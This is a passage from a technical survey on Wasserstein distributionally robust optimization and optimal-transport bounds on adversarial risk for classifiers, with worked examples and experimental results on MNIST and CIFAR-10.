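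In their simulation with ten features, much smaller radii were enough at 95 per cent confidence: about 0.2 for 10 examples, 0.02 for 100 and 0.003 for 1,000. They attribute the faster decline to the theorem's different rate for small samples. But the simulation checked only whether the worst-case risk exceeded the test loss, which can happen even when the ball does not contain the population distribution.

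They also argue that κ = ∞ expresses a belief that the input determines the label, because no distribution in the ball could then give both labels to the same input. This is a mistake, because κ = ∞ only prevents the adversary from changing labels as it moves probability. At any positive budget, the adversary can still move a little probability from a positive example to the input of a negative one and keep its label positive, which gives that input both labels.

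### Fixed labels and fixed label proportions

If no example can change its label, the label proportions stay fixed. They also stay fixed if the adversary flips the labels of equal amounts of positive and negative examples. A trainer who trusts the class frequencies but not the individual labels would allow such flips.

In the linear program on a finite grid, γᵢⱼ is the probability that moves from example i to point aⱼ. Its constraints so far fix only what leaves each example. Now let k(j) be the label at aⱼ, let q_k be the required share of label k, and add

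Σᵢⱼ γᵢⱼ over all j with k(j) = k equals q_k, for each label k.

These are constraints on the second marginal. Attach a multiplier ψ_k, of either sign, to each of them. The coefficient of γᵢⱼ in the Lagrangian becomes f(aⱼ) − λcᵢⱼ − φᵢ − ψ_k(j), where φᵢ is still the multiplier for the probability that leaves example i. The dual is therefore

minimize λρ + (1/n) Σᵢ φᵢ + Σ_k q_k ψ_k

subject to φᵢ ≥ f(aⱼ) − λcᵢⱼ − ψ_k(j) for all i and j, and λ ≥ 0.

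Each ψ_k is a penalty on every example that ends up with label k. The penalties are the same for all examples, and their best values depend on all the examples, so each example's attack can be chosen independently only when both λ and the penalties are fixed. Adding the same number to every ψ_k changes nothing, so two labels require only one extra variable, τ = ψ₋ − ψ₊.

For logistic regression with q_k equal to the sample proportions, τ appears only in the term for label flips, which becomes max(0, mᵢ − λκ − τ) for a positive example and max(0, mᵢ − λκ + τ) for a negative one. The problem is still convex, with one more variable to optimize. The same dual holds with unrestricted inputs if κ is finite, the budget is positive and the sample contains both labels, because the adversary can then change the proportions slightly in either direction without using the whole budget.

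A dataset has one positive example with margin 2 and one negative example with margin 1, and again ‖β‖_* = 1, κ = 1 and ρ = 0.1. Its ordinary average loss is 0.220.

| What stays fixed | Flipped probability, positive and negative | λ | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each example's label | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0.320 |
| The label proportions | 0.05 and 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.370 |
| Neither | 0.1 and 0 | 2 | 0.420 |

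In the middle row, the adversary must pair each flip of the positive example, which gains 2, with a flip of the negative one, which gains 1. The average gain is 1.5 per unit of budget. The optimal tax, τ = 0.5, lowers the first gain to 1.5 and raises the second to 1.5, so both flips have zero net gain at λ = 1.5. Without the tax, flipping the negative example at the same λ would give a net loss of 0.5. The best attack on one example therefore depends on the other's margin, which does not happen in the ordinary dual.

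Required proportions can also come from a source outside the sample, such as a census. If they differ from the sample's proportions, no distribution is permitted when κ is infinite.

If the trainer fixes the distribution of a continuous quantity such as age, the tax ψ becomes a function of that quantity, and the dual has to search over functions. *Data-Driven Nonparametric Robust Control under Dependence Uncertainty* (2022) considers a decision problem in which the distribution of each noise variable is known and only the dependence between them is uncertain. It uses a duality result by Gao and Kleywegt for Wasserstein balls with known marginals. With d components, the Lagrangian has one function ψ_k for each, and the attack on an example ẑ is

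sup over z of [ f(z) − λc(z, ẑ) − ψ₁(z₁) − … − ψ_d(z_d) ].

Each such constraint removes distributions from the ambiguity set, so it cannot raise the worst-case risk. It adds little computation for two labels but can add a lot for several continuous quantities.

### Protected attributes that are frozen or free

*Wasserstein Robust Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2021) assigns infinite transport cost to changing the label or a sensitive attribute, such as gender. The adversary can then change only the other features, so every combination of attribute and label keeps its probability. Many fairness criteria compare averages within these groups. When the group probabilities are fixed, the averages are linear in the distribution, which makes the worst case easier to compute. The paper obtains a finite optimization problem. *A Distributionally Robust Approach to Fair Classification*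 (2020) shows that fair logistic regression over a Wasserstein ball remains a tractable convex program for one measure of unfairness.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) instead sets the transport cost to zero between a person and their counterfactual twin, who has a different protected attribute. The paper assumes a structural causal model, a set of equations that computes each feature from its causes and a noise term. The twin has the same noise terms as the person, and the equations determine the twin's other features.

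In their example, gender G affects education E, and both affect income I:

E = G + noise, and I = G + 2E + noise.

Let G be 1 for men and 0 for women. A man with education 1 and income 1 has noise terms 0 and −2, so his twin is a woman with education 0 and income −2. The ordinary distance between them, the sum of the differences in education and income, is 4, although in the model they are the same person apart from gender. This distance also exaggerates small changes in education. A shift of 0.05 in the noise term for education also raises income by 0.1, so the total distance is 0.15. Ehyaei and colleagues avoid both problems by measuring changes in the noise terms.

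The dual has its usual form, but each attack now includes a free switch to the twin with the highest loss. Suppose a logistic classifier has coefficients w_G, w_E and w_I, labels stay fixed, p = 1, and the cost is the sum of the absolute changes in the two noise terms. The slope argument for fixed labels then gives

R(ρ) = (1/n) Σᵢ max(loss of example i, loss of its twin) + ρ max(|w_E + 2w_I|, |w_I|).

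The coefficient w_E + 2w_I measures the total effect of education on the score, including its effect through income. Twins always receive the same score if w_G + w_E + 3w_I = 0. Otherwise, the first term pushes the model towards equal treatment even at zero budget. Freezing gender does not have this effect, because the adversary then never compares a man with his female twin.

When changing the protected attribute has zero transport cost, the objective is therefore more conservative than ordinary training at every budget, including zero. For linear causal models, Ehyaei and colleagues derive exact penalties that remove the inner maximization, under mild conditions on the loss. For nonlinear models, they have only a first-order approximation. They also had to prove strong duality for their costs, because several standard theorems require a positive cost between distinct points.

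The cost depends on the causal model, so a wrong equation in the model would assign zero cost to the wrong changes. Ehyaei and colleagues give finite-sample error bounds for an estimated causal model, but their framework assumes that no hidden variable affects several features at once.

### Cutting the ball down with a second data set

The adversary also has less freedom if the distribution must lie close to two data sets. Selvi and colleagues add this constraint to their model, which combines fixed-radius attacks with a W₁ ball. The trainer has n₁ training examples zᵢ and n₂ auxiliary examples z′ⱼ, such as synthetic data or data from a related population. The adversary must choose a distribution within ρ₁ of the first data set and within ρ₂ of the second. If both balls contain the population distribution, so does their intersection, and the worst-case risk over the intersection is no higher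 than over either ball.

In the dual, let ℓ be the logistic loss after the worst fixed-radius attack. If P lies in both balls, a coupling joins P to each data set. We can link the two couplings at their common destinations, so that each bit of probability has an origin zᵢ in one data set and an origin z′ⱼ in the other. The dual therefore has two prices and two sets of marginal variables:

minimize λ₁ρ₁ + λ₂ρ₂ + (1/n₁) Σᵢ sᵢ + (1/n₂) Σⱼ tⱼ

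subject to sᵢ + tⱼ ≥ sup over z of [ ℓ(z) − λ₁c(z, zᵢ) − λ₂c(z, z′ⱼ) ] for all i and j.

Each attack now starts from a pair of examples. Even with both multipliers fixed, the problem doesn't split into independent attacks, because choosing the sᵢ and tⱼ is the dual of a transport problem between the two data sets.

The inner maximization is also harder. With one norm penalty, the maximizing input was either the original one or infinitely far away, but with two penalties centred on different inputs, it can lie elsewhere. Selvi and colleagues prove that the training problem is NP-hard even with one example in each data set.

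They therefore solve a convex problem that gives an upper bound. For each pair of examples and each destination label y, it splits the vector yβ into u + v, where u has dual norm at most λ₁ and v at most λ₂. The margin at any input x then differs from uᵀxᵢ + vᵀx′ⱼ by at most λ₁‖x − xᵢ‖ + λ₂‖x − x′ⱼ‖. The logistic loss has slope at most 1 in absolute value, so the two penalties cancel any gain from moving x. Setting v and λ₂ to zero gives the problem with one ball, so the bound is never worse than ignoring the auxiliary data, though it may exceed the true worst case. The number of constraints grows with n₁ × n₂. With 100 training and 200 auxiliary examples, there are 40,000 combinations of a pair and a label.

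Selvi and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, using 1,000 MNIST images and 1,000 auxiliary images by other writers. The table gives mean test error in per cent over 25 runs.

| Attack at test time | Ordinary training | Fixed radius | Fixed radius, auxiliary data mixed in | Fixed radius and one ball | Fixed radius and two balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.19 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
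| Euclidean, radius 128/255 | 99.93 | 3.36 | 2.54 | 2.40 | 2.12 |
| Largest coordinate, radius 8/255 | 100.00 | 2.60 | 2.38 | 2.20 | 1.95 |

Most of the improvement over fixed-radius training comes from the first ball, and the second reduces the error by another 0.1 to 0.3 points. On ten smaller data sets from the UCI repository, with attacks of Euclidean radius 0.05, two balls gave the lowest error every time, beating one ball by 0.02 to 3.9 points. In those tests, the auxiliary data came from a generator fitted to three times as many real examples as the training set contained, so the methods with auxiliary data had indirect access to more information.

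Selvi and colleagues used cross-validation to choose κ from 1, √d and d, where d is the number of features. They left out κ = ∞ because the fixed-radius attack already covers changes to the features but not to the labels.

The main practical difficulty is choosing the second radius, which has to cover the usually unknown distance between the population and the auxiliary distribution. Selvi and colleagues choose this radius by cross-validation too. The distance does not shrink as the samples grow, and they say the method is not useful when data are plentiful.

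### Moving examples and changing their weights

A Wasserstein adversary can move probability but can't reweight training examples without moving them. In *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory*, Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues (2023) allow both by giving each data point a second coordinate, a weight w ≥ 0 that starts at 1, and letting transport change the point and its weight together. A moved point v with weight w contributes w f(v) to the risk.

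The weights also have to satisfy a constraint. If only the overall average weight must be 1, the adversary can shift weight between examples. Attaching a multiplier ν to this condition gives the dual

minimize over λ ≥ 0 and ν: λρ + ν + (1/n) Σᵢ sup over v and w of [ w(f(v) − ν) − λc((v, w), (zᵢ, 1)) ].

All examples share ν, as they did the label taxes. If the average weight must instead be 1 for each original example separately, each example has its own νᵢ and its attack can again be computed independently. Blanchet and colleagues show that suitable costs and constraints recover both Wasserstein and divergence balls. They also show that some divergences penalize probability at new points at a fixed rate, however far those points are from the data. This rate resembles κ for labels, which doesn't depend on the input either.

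Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, study a version with two stages. The adversary first reweights the training examples and then transports the result, and the budget limits the divergence of the first stage plus the transport cost of the second. Suppose the first stage uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At price λ, the second stage turns each example's loss into φ_λ(zᵢ), so the first stage chooses weights qᵢ, which add up to 1, to maximize

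Σᵢ qᵢ φ_λ(zᵢ) − λ Σᵢ qᵢ log(n qᵢ).

The best qᵢ is proportional to exp(φ_λ(zᵢ)/λ). Substituting it gives

R(ρ) = min over λ > 0 of [ λρ + λ log( (1/n) Σᵢ exp(φ_λ(zᵢ)/λ) ) ].

Training uses the same attack on each example as in the ordinary dual, then gives more weight to examples with high penalized loss. The examples interact only through the sum inside the logarithm, so the extra computation is small. The objective is more conservative than with transport alone at the same budget, because the logarithm of an average exponential is at least the average of the exponents.

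Suppose a classifier has two equally weighted examples, moves are free within a fixed radius and impossible beyond it, and the adversary can make the classifier wrong on only one of the examples. With transport alone, the worst-case error is 0.5 at every budget. With reweighting and ρ = 0.1, the adversary can raise the error to about 0.72 by putting that much of the weight on the vulnerable example.

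Birrell and Shen also cover costs that relax the fixed radius. Moves of length up to ε have zero cost, longer ones cost ψ(‖x − x̂‖ − ε), and label changes remain impossible. If ψ(t) = t² and the loss changes by at most G per unit of distance, φ_λ exceeds the fixed-radius loss by at most G²/(4λ), so a large λ nearly recovers the usual fixed-radius attack.

For these transport costs, they bound the difference between the minimum robust risks on the sample and in the population for a fixed budget. If losses lie between 0 and B, the probability that either minimum exceeds the other by more than 2Dₙ + h is at most exp(−2nh²/B²). Here Dₙ measures the complexity of the model family and goes to zero with n under suitable assumptions. The bound holds even if the ball around the sample does not contain the population distribution, so it suits adversarial training, where the budget describes an attacker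 rather than sampling error.

With reweighting, the theorem covers only classification, and the bound has an extra term for each class. These terms are small only when the sample is large enough to represent the rarest class well. Since the adversary cannot change labels, it can increase a rare class's share only by putting more weight on the sample's examples of that class.

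## The best possible classifier against an adversary: a second duality, with the classifier as dual variable

The dual problems so far find the worst distribution for a given model. Suppose now that the learner may choose any classifier, not only one from a parametric family. The least adversarial risk then depends only on the data distribution and the perturbation radius ε, and no training method can go below it. For two equally likely classes and the 0-1 loss, *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) and *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) showed that this least risk can be found by solving an optimal transport problem. Its couplings pair examples of one class with examples of the other, rather than original points with moved ones as in the earlier problems.

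### Pairs of examples that can meet

Let P_A and P_B be the distributions of inputs in classes A and B. The adversary can move each input by at most ε and cannot change its label. If an A example and a B example are at most 2ε apart, the adversary can move both to their midpoint. The classifier gives the midpoint a single label, so it gets at least one of them wrong under attack. If the examples are more than 2ε apart, the adversary cannot move them to the same point, and some classifier gets both right.

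Let a pair have cost c(x, x′) = 1 if its members are more than 2ε apart and 0 otherwise. The least expected cost is

D = inf over couplings of P_A and P_B of Pr( d(X_A, X_B) > 2ε ).

Now take any classifier h. Let e_A(x) be 1 if the adversary can make h misclassify an A example at x, and 0 otherwise, and define e_B in the same way. For every pair,

e_A(x) + e_B(x′) ≥ 1 − c(x, x′).

Averaging over a coupling turns the left side into twice the adversarial risk of h, because each class has weight ½. The risk is therefore at least ½(1 − E[c]) for every coupling, and the best such bound is ½(1 − D). Bhagoji and colleagues and Pydi and Jog prove that the bound is exact:

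least adversarial risk = ½(1 − D).

When ε = 0, D is the total variation distance between the classes, and the formula gives the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can achieve without an adversary.

### The classifier as a Kantorovich potential

This transport problem fixes both marginals, so its dual has two functions, called Kantorovich potentials, in place of the earlier φ:

D = sup of E[g(X_B)] − E[f(X_A)], subject to g(x′) − f(x) ≤ c(x, x′) for all x and x′.

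Every classifier h gives such a pair, with f = e_A marking the A examples that the adversary can turn into errors and g = 1 − e_B marking the B examples that it cannot. The constraint is then the inequality above, rearranged. The dual objective is the share of B that g marks minus the share of A that f marks, which equals 1 − 2 × (adversarial risk of h). Minimizing the risk over classifiers is therefore the same as maximizing the dual objective over the potentials that come from classifiers.

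With finitely many examples, some classifier attains the supremum even though potentials may take values other than 0 and 1, because a transport problem whose costs are all 0 or 1 has optimal potentials with values 0 and 1. Bhagoji and colleagues note that the finite case is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem on bipartite graphs. The graph has an edge between an A example and a B example whenever the two can meet. When the examples are equally weighted, the adversary looks for the largest set of edges with no endpoint in common. The learner looks for the smallest set of examples that touches every edge, and accepts errors on those examples. By the theorem, the two sets have the same size.

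To turn 0-1 potentials back into a classifier, let U be the set of B examples with g = 1. The classifier labels every point within ε of U as B and every other point as A. No attack can push an example in U out of the B region. An attack can push an A example into that region only if the example lies within 2ε of some point of U. That pair then has cost 0, so the constraint forces f = 1 at the A example. Under attack, the classifier can therefore misclassify only A examples with f = 1 and B examples with g = 0, so its risk is at most ½(1 − D).

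For continuous distributions, Bhagoji and colleagues construct the potentials by following chains of paired points in an optimal coupling. Their theorem allows any measurable classifier and shows that one attains the minimum. Pydi and Jog restrict the classifier to closed regions and use Strassen's theorem. By that theorem, D is the largest value of P_B(U) − P_A(U^{2ε}) over closed sets U, where U^{2ε} contains all points within 2ε of U.

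### Four examples on a line

Put class A at 0 and 3 and class B at 1 and 5, each with probability ¼, and let ε = 0.6. The adversary can move two examples to the same point if they are at most 2ε = 1.2 apart, so only 0 and 1 qualify. The best coupling pairs 0 with 1 at cost 0 and 3 with 5 at cost 1. Hence D = ½, and the least adversarial risk is ¼.

The adversary attains this by moving the examples at 0 and 1 to 0.5 and leaving the others in place. At 0.5 there is now probability ¼ of each class, so whichever label the classifier gives that point, it is wrong with probability ¼. On the other side, at least two classifiers limit the adversary to ¼:

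| Region labelled B | f at 0 and 3 | g at 1 and 5 | Example lost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 to 5.6 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | B at 1 |
| 0.4 to 1.6, and 4.4 to 5.6 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | A at 0 |

Both pairs of potentials give a dual value of ½, the first as ½ − 0 and the second as 1 − ½. On unaltered data, the first classifier misclassifies the example at 1, while the second makes no errors. Minimizing adversarial risk alone can yield either classifier.

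As ε grows, the least risk is 0 until ε = 0.5, then ¼, and then ½ from ε = 1, when 3 can meet 5 as well. At that point no classifier does better than guessing. Pydi and Jog prove that this happens exactly when the ∞-Wasserstein distance between the classes is at most 2ε. Here the distance is 2. They also derive a lower bound from other Wasserstein distances,

least adversarial risk ≥ ½[1 − (W_p(P_A, P_B)/2ε)^p],

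but warn that it is often too loose to use. In this example W₁ is 1.5, so at ε = 1 the bound for p = 1 is 0.125, a quarter of the true value.

### When the adversary can move first

In adversarial training the adversary sees the classifier before choosing an attack. If it had to commit to a perturbed distribution first, and the learner then chose the best classifier for that distribution, the adversary could never do better:

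max over attacks of min over classifiers ≤ min over classifiers of max over attacks.

The two sides are equal in the four-point example, because moving 0 and 1 to 0.5 forces an error of ¼ even if the learner knows the move in advance. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) proves the equality for two classes under 0-1 loss, when the adversary can move each class's distribution anywhere within an ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius ε. In Euclidean space, the game also has a pure Nash equilibrium, meaning a single classifier and a single perturbed distribution that are best responses to each other.

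The proof extends to other complete separable metric spaces in which midpoints exist. Without midpoints, the formula with 2ε can fail. If 0 and 1 were the only possible data points and ε = 0.6, neither example could move, so the least risk would be 0. But the examples are less than 2ε = 1.2 apart, so the formula would give ½. Bhagoji and colleagues avoid this by giving a pair of examples cost 0 only if both can be moved to the same point.

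For Gaussian classes, the equality gives an explicit answer. Suppose class B has mean μ, class A has mean −μ, and both have the same covariance matrix. The adversary can commit to shifting every B example by −z and every A example by z, which brings the two means closer. Bhagoji and colleagues show that the best such shift sets a minimum error for every classifier and that a linear classifier attains this minimum, so the shift and the linear classifier are both optimal.

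With unit variances and a limit of ε on each coordinate, the adversary reduces each coordinate of μ by ε, or to zero if it is smaller than ε. For μ = (2, 0.5) and ε = 0.5, the second feature becomes useless. The best classifier without an adversary uses both features and has an error of about 2.0 per cent, which rises to 7.3 per cent under attack. The best robust classifier uses only the first feature, and its error is 2.3 per cent on unaltered data and 6.7 per cent under attack. The optimal classifier therefore depends on ε, and robustness here slightly reduces accuracy on unaltered data.

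The equilibrium classifier is one of the best replies to the worst distribution, but other best replies may not be robust. This is a difficulty for training in which the adversary moves first. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) suggests training in this order, with normal training on adversarially augmented data in place of adversarial training on normal data. In the four-point example, once the adversary has moved 0 and 1 to 0.5, a classifier that labels everything above 3.1 as B has an error of ¼ on the attacked data, which is the minimum. But a fresh attack can move the A example at 3 to 3.6, which raises the error to ½.

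### When the learner needs to randomize

A randomized classifier gives each input a probability for each label and then draws the label. The adversary knows the probabilities but not the draw. If the adversary could see the draw before attacking, randomizing would not help.

For two classes and a fixed radius ε, the learner gains nothing by randomizing. Let q(x) be the probability that a randomized classifier labels x as B. Each threshold t between 0 and 1 gives a deterministic classifier that labels x as B when q(x) exceeds t. For an A example, the randomized classifier's worst-case error is the largest value of q within ε. If t is drawn uniformly, this is also the probability that some point within ε has q above t, which is the deterministic classifiers' average worst-case error on that example. The same reasoning covers B examples. The randomized classifier's risk is therefore the average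 risk of the deterministic classifiers, so at least one of them does no worse than the randomized classifier.

The argument fails when the adversary has a shared budget. Suppose an example labeled A is at 0 and an example labeled B is at 1, each with probability ½, and the adversary can move examples by 0.1 on average. The best deterministic classifier has its boundary at ½. The adversary can move probability 0.2 a distance of ½ to reach that boundary, which produces an error of 0.2. A randomized classifier can instead assign label B with probability x at each point x between 0 and 1. Moving an example by t then adds only t to its error, so the whole budget produces an error of 0.1.

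A shared budget can also raise the least risk. Pydi and Jog illustrate this with class A uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, class B concentrated at 0, and a radius of ¾, but their formula gives a least risk of ½ for both adversaries at that radius. The risks differ at a smaller radius, such as 0.3. The fixed-radius adversary can then confuse only the A examples below 0.6 with B, so the least risk is 0.3. The W₁ distance between the two distributions is ½, so an adversary with a W₁ radius of 0.3 for each class can make them identical, which raises the least risk to 0.5.

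### Several classes: covering the moved data

*The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2022) extends the theory to K classes. In its formulation, the learner can randomize, label changes have infinite cost, and the adversary faces a transport penalty instead of a budget. If the transport cost is zero for moves within distance ε and infinite beyond it, this is again the fixed-radius problem.

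Let μ_k be the part of the data distribution with label k, and let μ̃_k be the same part after the attack. If the attack is known, the best classifier gives each point the label with the most probability there. The probability it classifies correctly is the total mass of the smallest measure m that is at least as large as every μ̃_k everywhere. The adversary wants this covering measure to be small, so it piles different classes on top of one another. The least risk is one minus the value of

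minimize m(𝒳) + Σ_k OT_c(μ̃_k, μ_k) over m and μ̃₁, …, μ̃_K, subject to m ≥ μ̃_k for every k,

where m(𝒳) is the total mass of m. In the four-point example, m puts ¼ on each of 0.5, 3 and 5, for a total of ¾ and a risk of ¼.

García Trillos and colleagues call this a generalized barycenter problem. An ordinary Wasserstein barycenter is a distribution with the least total transport cost to several given distributions. A generalized barycenter only has to cover each moved class, so a class may use just part of it. They prove that the problem is equivalent to a multimarginal transport problem, in which a coupling joins K points at a time instead of two. They also show that an optimal attack never needs to bring more than K examples together at any location. Algorithms that solve the transport problem and its dual together return the optimal attack and the optimal classifier.

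With n equally weighted examples and a fixed radius, we can write the problem as a linear program. Call a set S of examples a group if its members all have different labels and can all reach some common point. An example on its own is also a group. The adversary chooses the probability w_S that it piles up for each group:

minimize Σ_S w_S, subject to w_S ≥ 0 and Σ w_S over the groups containing i = 1/n, for every i.

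The dual has one variable sᵢ for each example, the probability that the randomized classifier still gets it right under the worst attack:

maximize (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ, subject to Σ sᵢ over i in S ≤ 1, for every group S.

The constraint holds because the label probabilities at the group's common point add up to one. For two classes, the largest groups are pairs, and the program reduces to the earlier matching problem.

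Three classes are enough to make randomization necessary even at a fixed radius. Suppose one example of each class sits at each corner of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, and the adversary can move each example by up to ε = 0.55. It can move any two examples to the same point, but not all three, because the centre is 0.577 from each corner. A deterministic classifier can protect only one example, so its risk is at least ⅔. A randomized classifier can achieve a risk of ½ by giving each example's own label probability ½ everywhere the adversary can move that example. No classifier can do better, because the adversary can force a risk of ½ by splitting each example's probability equally between the midpoints of the two sides that meet at its corner.

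The gap of ⅙ arises because the three examples form a triangle, which is a cycle of odd length. With two classes, every edge joins an A example to a B example, so there are no odd cycles and the linear program has a whole-number solution. With three classes, odd cycles can occur, and the best sᵢ may be fractions. Once ε reaches 0.577, the adversary can move all three examples to the same point, and randomizing no longer helps.

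García Trillos and colleagues find no duality gap when classifiers can be randomized, for any lower semicontinuous cost that meets a compactness condition. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) considers losses other than 0-1 loss.

### Surrogate losses and the optimal attack

Without an adversary, the best score at each input for a surrogate such as the logistic or exponential loss depends only on the class probabilities at that input. With an adversary, the score at one point also affects the worst loss of every example within ε, so we can't minimize the loss one point at a time, and it isn't obvious that a best classifier exists.

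Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, prove a minimax theorem for two classes in Euclidean space. The loss φ(s), where s is the score in favour of the correct label, must be non-negative, non-increasing and lower semicontinuous, and must approach zero as s grows, but it need not be convex. For any such loss, swapping the minimum over classifiers and the maximum over attacked distributions does not change the value. An optimal classifier and an optimal attacked distribution both exist, and they satisfy a complementary slackness condition. The classifier may need infinite scores. For example, exponential loss e^(−s) has no finite minimizer at a point that only one class can reach.

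Complementary slackness implies that an optimal attack for the game is a strongest attack against every classifier that minimizes the adversarial surrogate risk. The four-point example has the same property for 0-1 loss, since moving 0 and 1 to 0.5 causes an error of ¼ for both classifiers in the table. Frank and Niles-Weed suggest that this property might explain transfer attacks, in which adversarial examples made for one network also fool another. The theorem concerns exact minimizers over all functions, so it gives more reason to expect transfer between well-trained robust models than between ordinary networks.

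Adversarial classification error can stay above its minimum even as the adversarial surrogate loss approaches its own. Suppose one A example and one B example both lie at 0. Labelling everything A gives an adversarial error of ½, the best possible. Suppose instead that a classifier assigns score s to the right of 0 and −s to the left, where positive scores mean B. The adversary moves the A example right and the B example left, so both are misclassified and the error is 1 for every s > 0. Yet the adversarial logistic loss is log(1 + eˢ), which approaches log 2 as s goes to zero, and no classifier can achieve a lower loss than log 2.

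The ramp loss avoids this because it equals 1 at a score of zero. Frank and Niles-Weed's follow-up, *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023), uses a loss of this type to recover the result for classification error. At the optimal attacked distribution, the least possible ramp loss equals the Bayes error. The Bayes error is at most the adversarial error of the classifier that minimizes adversarial ramp loss, and that error is at most the classifier's adversarial ramp loss. The first and last quantities are equal by the minimax theorem, so all of them are equal, and the classifier also minimizes adversarial classification error.

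### Lower bounds computed from images

For two equal-sized sets of images, computing D is a matching problem. Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes, 3 and 7, in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. For each radius ε, they computed the distance from every image in one class to every image in the other, marked the pairs more than 2ε apart, and found the matching with the fewest marked pairs.

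They compared the resulting bound with the loss of adversarially trained networks under PGD attacks on the same task. With Euclidean perturbations, the networks' loss exceeded the bound, and the gap grew with the radius, most on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training failed to converge beyond radii of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Since PGD may miss the worst attack, the true gap is at least as large as the measured one.

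When the limit is on the largest change in any pixel, the bounds are mostly zero. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the bound was almost always zero until ε = 0.5, at which any two images with pixel values between 0 and 1 can be changed into the same image. On CIFAR-10 it became positive only after 0.2, while the defences available at the time had shown robustness only up to 0.1. Pydi and Jog repeated the calculation for classes 3 and 5, using samples of 5,000 images per class for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN's street-number images. On CIFAR-10 they found that the least risk was still zero at a radius of 40/255, five times the usual test radius of 8/255.

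These zeros apply to the sampled images, and the population may be harder to classify. The best classifier for a sample can adapt to it, so its risk on that sample is on average no higher than the lowest possible risk in the population. Pydi and Jog therefore also replaced each image with a Gaussian cloud of noisy copies, which makes the classes overlap. On CIFAR-10 with Euclidean radius 3, the bound rose from 0 to 0.25 when the noise parameter was half the mean distance between images of the two classes. But this distance accumulates over 3,072 pixel values, so two images that differ by 0.3 at each value are about 17 apart, and half of that is more than eight times the full range of a pixel. The 0.25 bound therefore applies to images dominated by noise and is weak evidence about natural ones.

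### Why a network can do much worse than the bound

The lower bound holds for every classifier, so it also holds for any restricted family, but every classifier in the family may have a risk well above it. Suppose the learner in the four-point example can use only a single threshold, with A on one side and B on the other. The classes alternate along the line, so every threshold makes at least one error, even without an adversary. For ε below 0.5, the best threshold has a risk of ¼, while the unrestricted minimum is 0. At ε = 0.6, a threshold at 4 happens to attain the unrestricted minimum of ¼.

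On a finite sample, the best unrestricted classifier can protect an example by assigning its label to a small ball around it. A zero bound on CIFAR-10 therefore means that the sampled images of the two classes are far enough apart that all of them can be protected. It doesn't imply that a network of a given size can represent such a classifier, that training can find it, or that it would work on new images. A positive bound is more informative, because it means that no architecture can protect every image in that sample.

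With a restricted family of classifiers, exchanging the minimum and maximum may also be invalid. Because the expected loss is linear in the adversary's distribution, the exchange is valid if the loss is suitably continuous and convex in the parameters, and the parameter set is compact and convex. Linear models with logistic loss have this convexity, but neural networks generally do not. One remedy is to let the learner choose a probability distribution over parameters, since the average loss is linear in that distribution. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) studies such mixtures.

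García Trillos and García Trillos turn the idea into an algorithm that updates the learner and the adversary together, whereas standard adversarial training searches for a new attack after each change to the model. The adversary has several copies of each training example, and the learner has a population of parameter vectors. At every step, the copies move by gradient ascent on the penalized loss, which is the loss minus the transport cost, while the parameter vectors move by gradient descent on the loss. The algorithm also shifts weight toward copies with a high penalized loss and away from parameter vectors with a high loss.

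In a very wide network with one hidden layer, each parameter vector describes one neuron, so a distribution over parameters describes the whole network. The learner therefore does not need to draw labels at random. In the limit of many particles and long training times, the method approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes bounded domains and Lipschitz gradients, so it does not cover ordinary ReLU networks.

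## Training methods that learn or eliminate the price of transport

WRM, the method of Sinha and colleagues, fixes λ before training, so the budget depends on the model. Two later approaches to training neural networks fix the budget instead. One updates λ along with the network's weights. The other solves for the best λ with a formula that is accurate for small budgets, which removes λ from the training problem.

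### Storing each input twice

*A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2022) takes the first approach. The framework is meant to cover forms of adversarial training whose loss compares an attacked image with the original. Worst-case risk over an ordinary Wasserstein ball cannot express such a loss, because an expected loss under P depends only on where the probability ends up. If two different images move to the same point, the loss there also depends on where each one started.

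Their solution is to store each example as a triple (x, x, y). The adversary may move the first copy of the input to x′ at a finite cost, while moving the second copy or changing the label has infinite cost. A loss g(x′, x, y) can then use both the attacked and the original input. The dual on this enlarged space is

minimize over θ and λ ≥ 0: λρ + (1/n) Σᵢ sup over x′ of [ g(x′, xᵢ, yᵢ) − λc(x′, xᵢ) ].

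The theory sets the cost c to the distance d(x′, x) when this is at most ε and to infinity otherwise, and it sets the budget ρ to ε. Every permitted move then costs at most ε, so the average cost stays within the budget even if the adversary moves every example to its worst point within ε. The worst-case risk is therefore the average, over examples, of the largest value of g within distance ε of each example. The dual objective is at least this large for every λ > 0 and approaches it as λ goes to zero.

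Bui and colleagues started from a duality theorem that requires a finite transport cost. This cost can be infinite, so they proved a version of the theorem that allows it when the loss is bounded above. The theorem of Zhang, Yang and Gao also covers this cost.

### PGD training, TRADES and MART as special cases

Let h(x) be the network's vector of predicted label probabilities, CE the cross-entropy loss and β > 0 a weight. Three choices of g give three existing training methods.

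PGD training, in the form that also includes the loss on unaltered images, minimizes the average of

CE(h(x), y) + β max over x′ within ε of CE(h(x′), y).

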